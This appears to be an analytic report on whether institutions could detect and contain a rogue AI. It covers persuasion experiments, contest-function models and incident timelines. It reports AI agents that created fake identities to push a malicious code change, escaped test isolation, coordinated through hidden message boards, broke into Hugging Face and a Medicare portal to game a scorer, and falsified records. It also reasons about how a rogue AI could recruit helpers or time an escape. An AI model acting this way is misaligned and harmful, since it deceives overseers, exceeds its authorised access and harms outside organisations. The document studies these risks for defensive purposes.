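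In the fourth experiment, people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without those limits. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so an AI willing to lie would have more claims to choose from.

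During AISI's July test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve a hacking challenge by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

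AISI found 19 such unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, so about one in five Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action. AISI had switched off safety filters, given the agents internet access and not told them to leave real people alone. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended limits. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

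The maintainer's refusal is reassuring, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A human attacker has already succeeded at something similar. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan control over releases, and in 2024 the attacker inserted a back door. An engineer discovered it within weeks because he noticed that logging in took half a second too long.

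### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Even a superhuman persuader may not be able to talk most people into doing most things. Listeners have existing beliefs and limited attention, and the AI's effects in the experiments faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, the human canvassers' effect on views was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

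The AI's main method is also limited by how fast people read. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, which take a typical adult more than seven minutes to read, or about half of a 14-minute conversation. An AI could not triple that amount unless people gave it much more time. It might get better at choosing the few claims that would persuade a particular person, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that would help.

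Changing an opinion is also much easier than getting someone to betray an employer. The participants in the experiments risked at most a pound, while a guard who unlocks a door for a rogue AI may lose his job and go to prison. The participants were also talking to strangers. Unfamiliarity may not protect people for long, because an AI that has worked with someone for years is no longer a stranger. In Herbig's latest group, friends or family had recruited about 40 per cent of the spies who didn't volunteer.

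A rogue AI doesn't have to persuade most people, however. If one person in 1,000 would help it and it contacts 5,000, it has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. But some people will report it. If one in 50 does, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.02), or about 5 per cent. An AI could improve these odds by looking for people who were lonely, in debt or angry with their employer, or by hiding what it was asking for. An institution could reduce the AI's chances by making it easy to report suspicious requests and by taking those reports seriously. Recruiting is therefore risky for an AI that needs to stay hidden, even if it is very persuasive.

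Other AI systems are possible recruits too. In AISI's test, the agent also planted instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them. These systems have no family to support and no fear of prison, and an instruction that works on one copy may work on all of them.

### When an AI could do without people

A rogue AI would need human workers until machines could keep its computers running without them. People operate power stations, replace failed parts and make new chips. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, and its suppliers employ many more. If the AI killed or drove away these workers too early, its computers would eventually stop running.

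This dependence protects people less in a short conflict than in a long one. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. Electricity is a more urgent problem for the AI, because a national grid could fail soon after its operators walked out. But a small site with solar panels and batteries might run for years.

An AI may also need human workers without needing the incumbent. Most electricians will repair a generator for whoever pays them, and they may not know that the customer is an AI. To deny the AI their labour, a government would have to identify its sites and persuade or order everyone with the right skills to stay away.

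People disagree about when machines could replace these workers. Those who expect it soon point out that AI could help design robots and guide unskilled people through difficult jobs. Factories can also quickly change what they make, as American carmakers did when they switched to aircraft and tanks during the Second World War. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, robots can run the economy by 2030 and the AI then kills nearly everyone.

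People who expect full independence much later emphasise how varied physical work is. A robot that can pack boxes in a warehouse may be useless in a flooded substation. Robots also need motors, bearings and sensors from thousands of suppliers, each with its own staff and machines. A smarter AI could design replacements faster, but somebody would still have to build and test them, and electricity companies already wait two years or more for some large transformers. For now, these reasons seem to make full independence unlikely within a year or two, but they have little bearing on what could happen over a decade or more. An AI that could wait would have good reason to cooperate until the robots were ready.

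### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may give up their position without any AI trying to take it. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken. Something similar has happened in some countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens.

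Each step can look sensible to the people taking it. A company replaces its accountants because its competitors have, and a ministry lets software draft its rules because the software is faster. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that rely on AI can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control over the future, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

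*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this process, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to live. It describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. That event could be a rogue AI, which would then face a defender that had already lost much of its strength.

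Critics doubt that the process would go uninterrupted for so long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human influence. People who are losing their jobs still have votes, and they can strike or demand a share of the profits while employers still need some of them. Unrest might also frighten off the investors who pay for new data centres. These responses would work best early, before people had lost most of their bargaining power, but the danger would also be hardest to see then.

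The same process would make containment more disruptive. When developers paused the training of some models in 2026, they bore most of the burden. If AI systems ran payrolls, hospitals and the food supply, switching them off for a week could do more harm than a minor incident, so officials would hesitate to do it. An institution can reduce this problem by keeping enough trained staff to work without AI and having them practise regularly, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. That costs money every year, so a competitor that doesn't do it can charge less.

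## The time it takes to detect, attribute and act

Every advantage an institution has over an adversary depends on acting in time. A company that keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI systems still has to switch those systems off soon enough. A police force with a thousand officers, a full archive and a valid warrant fails to contain a suspect if it reaches the airport after the suspect's flight has left.

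A response has four steps. The defender has to notice that something is wrong (detection), establish who or what is doing it (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action). If these take t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄, containment requires

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T

where T is the time the adversary needs, from its first harmful act, to do irreversible harm or move out of reach.

Suppose a thief with a stolen banking password needs 40 minutes to send the money abroad. The bank's software takes 5 minutes to flag an odd transfer, an employee takes 20 to reach the customer and confirm the theft, a manager takes 10 to approve a freeze, and the freeze takes 1. The bank finishes with 4 minutes to spare. If the manager is away for half an hour first, the thief gets the money out, even though the bank has the same records, staff and legal powers.

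A more capable adversary can shorten T by working faster, and can delay detection and attribution by hiding better. Unless it can mislead the people making the decision, it has less influence over how long the defender takes to decide and act, which depends mostly on how the defender has organised itself.

The defender can also change the order of the steps. The bank could freeze the account first and phone the customer afterwards, at the cost of annoying some honest customers. Suppose a needless stop costs C, and stopping at once when the alarm is real prevents harm worth H. If a fraction q of alarms are real, stopping at every alarm pays when qH > (1 − q)C, or

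q > C / (H + C)

If halting a test costs an AI developer $100,000 and an attack would do $20 million of damage, halting is worth the cost if at least one alarm in 200 is real.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Smith and colleagues ran a crisis exercise on rogue AI, "Robot Insurgency", four times at RAND in 2025. It dealt mainly with attribution and decision-making. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

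In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking control of factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so guessing wrong in the first week might have made the right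 response impossible a week later.

They therefore also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can take these measures without waiting for attribution, just as the bank freezes an account before phoning the customer.

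Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough. They wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, but noted that most people with the skills work for AI companies. They also noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They wanted secure communications, backup systems and a plan for finding and shutting down affected machines, and thought the United States had not yet done the thinking such a plan would need.

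A two-hour role-play can show which questions officials would ask first and which of their options conflict, but not how long attribution would take or whether any response would work. The designers revealed the attacker after a week in the scenario, and nobody had to carry out a response. Some players said that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario, the AI had already spread across the world. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. Everyone discussed the attacker's identity, which is unsurprising because the designers kept it secret in the first turn. It is more informative that the players discovered for themselves that their responses were incompatible.

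RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents points to a likely delay in deciding to act. AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem and set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Without a threshold, whoever is on duty has to decide whether a strange alert matters. The report recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. It also warns that detection relies largely on the developers themselves, with little independent checking.

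### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff faced this kind of decision within a year. In the summer of 2026, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the test with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

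METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board they had set up inside a service OpenAI provided for installing software. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

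The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software service, and takes it offline |
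| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to an intrusion into its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test |
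| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software using a language model to sort security warnings picked out the important ones. The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. It could do all this on its own authority because it controlled the machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it.

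Two days was too slow to protect everything. OpenAI reports that the agents went from a foothold on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and they had copied private data by the time the attack ended. They did much of this over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

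Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board dropped sharply towards the end of the next day. The defenders may have been facing far fewer agents by then.

Attribution took longer. When Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, it could not name a suspect or even the model involved. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply, nine days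 after the break-in began, that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Luck may have shortened those nine days. OpenAI was looking for stolen credentials only because agents had also attacked its own systems and set off an alarm. If they had not attacked OpenAI, the search might have taken longer. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records and might eventually have made the connection itself.

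Schneier (2026) remarks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For several days, this attack could also have been wrongly blamed on a foreign government, since an American company with an unidentified attacker in its systems might well have suspected one. The players at RAND had to advise the president in less time than this attribution took.

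OpenAI lost even more time deciding whether to stop the test. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly traced it to agents using the software service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. An alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, though only "with the benefit of hindsight". But no customers depended on the test, so stopping it needlessly would have done little harm.

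When OpenAI did act, on 5 July, its repairs held for about three days. It removed the agents' shared password, blocked the flaw they had used and told the software's maker about it. The managers running incident response did not yet appreciate how much the agents' messages to one another mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the next day agents trained while the earlier board existed found a new way to leave messages.

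Even after attribution, switching everything off took more than a week. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. These models were research prototypes on the developer's own computers, so they should have been among the easiest AI systems to turn off.

Hugging Face also had trouble with its tools. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run itself, and says it finished in hours what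 would normally take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR's review covered the agents' behaviour but excluded OpenAI's investigation and response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they let the test continue, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

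### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, the government found out only because OpenAI told it almost three months later.

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, it got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. The portal held no patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that a minister released to parliament in November, which allow an unusually exact timeline. The break-in happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

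| Event | Date (2026) | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

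The government's delay after OpenAI's email arrived was small by comparison. OpenAI had sent the email to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. If Services Australia had unplugged the portal as soon as the email arrived, the total would have fallen only from 88 days to 83. Faster detection by the government or an earlier email from OpenAI would have saved far more time.

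After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched old records for misbehaviour and found the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that this had been a mistake and that it was better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

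Nobody stopped this agent. Services Australia used its authority over its own website to close the portal, but the agent's activity had probably ended by then, since OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept its access. If the agent had been after something valuable, the government could not have responded in time.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia rated the incident as low impact and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect "relatively minor". A team with many reports to check should not treat each one as an emergency. But the low rating rested partly on OpenAI's account of its own agent, which Services Australia was still comparing with its logs three days after it closed the portal.

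The breach also shows that a company can record an incident long before detecting it. OpenAI had a record of what the agent did, but that run was one of billions of test and training runs. The week before the parliamentary hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 processors. By the time of the hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

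### Other breaches, pauses and inquiries

Like OpenAI, Anthropic discovered breaches late. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. By then it had set reporting deadlines of six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation.

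Developers also began pausing work on their own models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

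On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the training run, whereas its staff had let the test continue after the alert in June. Within days the company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press links this wider pause to the discovery that agents had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

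These pauses show that a developer can act on a large scale within days once its leaders decide to. They are weaker evidence that it would act in time, since the August pauses came weeks after the attacks. The pauses also cost the companies money and gave competitors an opportunity, so a developer under more commercial pressure might wait longer for proof.

A developer can act faster by deciding in advance who can shut an agent down. A contributor to a newsletter from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack that he helped write. The post-mortem proposes that every agent should have a named human owner and that somebody should already have authority to shut it down. An on-call engineer could then stop a test at night without having to find a manager. As with the bank's freeze, the engineer will sometimes stop harmless work.

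Official inquiries have moved more slowly. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Ministers have considered whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether to make companies report AI security incidents, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in addition to the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several developers.

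Criminal law may not fit such cases well. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that a student released on the internet in 1988. A commenter replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, while OpenAI looks reckless at most. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

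### Agents that were not fighting back

Both incidents tested how quickly institutions respond more than how well they could contain a determined opponent. The agents were trying to pass a test or answer a question, and they broke rules that stood in the way. There is no evidence that they were trying to escape human control permanently. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, pointed out that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulated the result.

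The agents put effort into concealment, but they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Greenblatt says the ones the investigators saw were trials and were easy to notice. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the original transcripts after the fact.

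That is reassuring about these agents' aims but makes the response times look worse. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents, although their records were largely intact and they had set off alarms in its systems. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would have good reason to leave its developer's systems alone until it had copies elsewhere, and to start when fewer staff were likely to be working, such as on a Friday night.

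A rogue AI could also prepare for the clean-up by leaving itself a way to regain access. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. Nothing suggests that the earlier agents left the keys for that purpose.

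## At what capability gap the advantages would fail

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, and the companies involved still struggled to respond in time. Against a more capable AI trying to escape, the defenders' advantages might weaken a little with each improvement in the AI, or they might hold almost perfectly for years and then fail within months. A contest function, which calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' resources and effectiveness, shows how the same steady rate of improvement could produce either pattern.

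### Turning resources into odds

Economists use contest functions to study lawsuits, elections, lobbying and wars. The most common version, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, depends on the ratio between what the two sides put in. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that it is easy to adjust each side's resources for how effective they are. With that adjustment, the defender's chance of winning is

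P = (E₁R₁)^m / ((E₁R₁)^m + (E₂R₂)^m)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the resources of the defender and the adversary, such as staff or computers. E₁ and E₂ are how much each side gets out of one unit of resources, so they compare one officer with one criminal rather than a whole police force with one criminal. The exponent m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes m in terms of noise. When m is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery, and when m is very large, the stronger side always wins. Lanchester's equations are the extreme case of a large m because they include no randomness.

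Suppose the defender has 1,000 times the adversary's resources, and the adversary gradually becomes more effective.

| Adversary's effectiveness (defender = 1) | Defender's chance, m = 1 | Defender's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The odds are even in both columns when the adversary is 1,000 times as effective, because its effectiveness then cancels out the defender's resources. But the decline is much steeper when m is 3. For the defender's chance to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, the adversary has to become 81^(1/m) times as effective, which is 81 times if m is 1 but only about 4.3 times if m is 3. If the adversary's effectiveness doubled every year, the fall would take more than six years if m is 1 and about two if m is 3. If m were 10, it would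 take less than eight months, which would look to the defender like a sudden collapse even though the adversary was improving at the same steady rate.

A high m also gives the defender less warning. Once the adversary is 100 times as effective, a defender with an m of 1 loses one contest in eleven, so it probably knows it has a problem. A defender with an m of 3 loses one in a thousand and might reasonably conclude that its methods work. If the adversary then becomes another ten times as effective, either defender loses half its contests.

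Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict with an AI system. It is probably higher in a long campaign than in a single raid, because luck tends to average out. If the stronger side wins each round 60 per cent of the time, it will win a majority of 101 independent rounds about 98 per cent of the time. Measuring m is difficult even for ordinary contests. Jia and colleagues note that researchers usually can't observe how much effort each side makes, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale and intelligence. They also cite a survey which concluded that distinguishing two of the main formulas would take an unrealistic amount of data.

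Small changes to the formula can greatly shift the break-even point. In one version that Jia and colleagues describe, the exponent applies to resources but not to effectiveness. If m is 3, a defender with 1,000 times the adversary's resources then has even odds when the adversary is a billion times as effective, rather than a thousand times. Under Lanchester's square law, which works similarly, the break-even point is a million times. The gap at which defenders would start to lose therefore depends heavily on whether their numbers reinforce one another, as in an open gunfight, or only add up, as in a series of duels.

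Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R₂ − R₁)))

The constant k plays a similar role to m. The Elo formula for chess has the same shape, with ratings in place of resources. If k is 0.04, a side with 20 units against 10 wins about 60 per cent of the time, but a side with 200 against 100 wins about 98 per cent. Under the ratio formula with an m of 1, both would win 67 per cent. If the difference formula is right and both sides keep growing at the same rate, the leading side's slight edge will become near-certain victory, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

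According to Hirshleifer, the ratio formula suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay fully effective. The difference formula suits conflicts where the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Hunting a rogue AI across the internet seems closer to the second case. Under the difference formula, a side with no resources still wins about 2 per cent of the time against 100 units in the example above, whereas under the ratio formula it always loses.

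Under the ratio formula in Hirshleifer's basic model, the two sides never both stay peaceful, because if one made no effort, the other could win everything with a tiny one. Under the difference formula, a side can sensibly make no effort if it would lose more by fighting than it would gain. A weak AI system might behave well for this reason, in which case its developer could learn little from that behaviour about what it would do with better odds.

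### What the formulas leave out

In the table, the adversary's effectiveness rises without limit, but the world may be too unpredictable for that. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, bases this argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, however large the computer. If errors double every day, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecasts. The paper also reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. It is an open question whether whole brains do, but if people are partly unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control them precisely for long.

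Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where limits on computation hold people back. The slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology* list two other kinds of limit on human ability. Some tasks, such as writing, have inherent limits, while medical research is limited by a lack of knowledge. Even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see whether the patients in a trial recover.

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that prediction matters less to someone who can keep correcting course. People cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. An AI wouldn't have to know how a guard would answer a question if it had prepared a reply to every likely answer. But one reader noted that defenders can correct course too, and can make themselves unpredictable by using randomness that the adversary can't influence.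 If a guard rolls dice to choose his patrol times, a genius can't predict them any better than anyone else can.

Another reader pointed out that an AI able to do the work of trillions of clever people at a hundred times their speed would be far ahead of humanity without being omniscient. A ceiling on ability therefore helps the defender only if it is low enough. In the example where the defender has 1,000 times the resources, a ceiling of 10,000 times the defender's effectiveness would hardly matter, but an adversary that could never become more than 300 times as effective would leave the defender with a 77 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 97 per cent if m is 3.

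A new technology could also make the defender's resources irrelevant. For centuries a town could hold off a large army from behind high stone walls. In the fifteenth century heavy cannon made many of those walls nearly useless, although the towns had as much stone as before. If an adversary 100 times as effective as the defender invents something that cuts the defender's useful resources from 1,000 to 10, the defender's chance of success falls from 91 to 9 per cent with an m of 1, and from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent with an m of 3, even if the adversary becomes no more skilful after making the invention.

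Inventions usually require experiments, materials and factories, which give the defender time to notice and copy them. European towns took decades to build low, thick walls that could withstand cannon. Attackers can also move faster than most users of a new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who generally expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, accept in a 2026 post in their newsletter that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new tools.

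Finally, the defender's advantages may fail together because they depend on the same people or computers. Suppose each of the five advantages would stop a particular attack half the time. If they are independent, all five fail about 3 per cent of the time. But suppose police radios, cameras, warrants, payment systems and passport checks all rely on one login service, and the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of taking it over. The chance that all five fail is then more than 22 per cent, and strengthening any one advantage would hardly reduce it. Requiring one official to approve every emergency measure would create the same problem.

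Kapoor and Narayanan make a related case against relying on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some success because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so a policy that depends on one will be brittle, and they prefer to spread defences throughout society. This would help only if the defences were separate, which they would not be if, for example, a thousand hospitals all bought the same security software.

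### Reasons to expect the advantages to last

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable without any obvious limit, but they deny that capability must turn into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People would lose control only if AI became more capable and they then let it become powerful. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can prevent the second step, so they try to make AI systems want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

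They suggest methods that engineers already use. One is least privilege, giving a program access only to what it needs for its task. Others include circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, reversible actions, and mathematical proofs that critical software works as intended. They expect companies to adopt such controls partly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

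They also argue that an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. A person with a calculator can do arithmetic as fast as the calculator. If people can add each new AI system to their tools, the capability gap between AI and people may never become very large.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that this makes humans equal to AI by definition. Chess players made an argument similar to the essay's after computers began to beat them. Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which for years played better than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. The reply cites protein structure prediction as a counterexample, since speed was not the obstacle there, yet people reached about 40 per cent accuracy and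 the AI system AlphaFold about 90 per cent.

The chess example weakens the idea that people will keep up with AI more than the idea that they can keep control of it. A player who adds nothing to a computer's moves can still switch it off. But if he interferes, he will lose to anyone who lets the computer play unsupervised, so he has a reason to stop. Companies and armies may face the same pressure to hand decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to limit this among companies, but they exclude military AI from their analysis, even though armies may have the strongest incentive to hand over control.

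Their argument is also mainly about the coming decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject the idea of a very fast takeoff and see no need to envision a world further ahead than the one they describe. They therefore argue that a huge gap in power won't open up soon, not that institutions would survive one.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that a large gap in intelligence would be decisive in itself. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that humans came to dominate other animals by accumulating knowledge and cooperating, not through individual intelligence, and that a new AI system would face all that knowledge and cooperation at once. She adds that the usual argument for catastrophe also seems to apply to large corporations. They can do things that no individual can, and their goals don't perfectly match everyone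 else's, yet they have not destroyed humanity.

Corporations are only partly reassuring as a precedent, because they consist of people. Employees can resign, refuse orders or talk to the police, and most of them would not take part in a plan to kill their own families. They also think at human speed. An AI organisation made up of copies might have none of these limits. It could also learn most of humanity's written knowledge in training, and so share part of the advantage we have over other animals. Cooperation is harder to copy, because an AI can't acquire the trust of people such as bank managers from training data.

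Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that forecasts of disaster often have the attacker improve while the defenders do not. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses that scenario's deadlier ending, in which the AI uses biological weapons. Buterin thinks a world with such advanced technology would also have better air filters, rapid detection of new viruses and much faster production of treatments. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix the flaws in important software, and people could have their own AI assistants to warn them when another AI tried to manipulate them.

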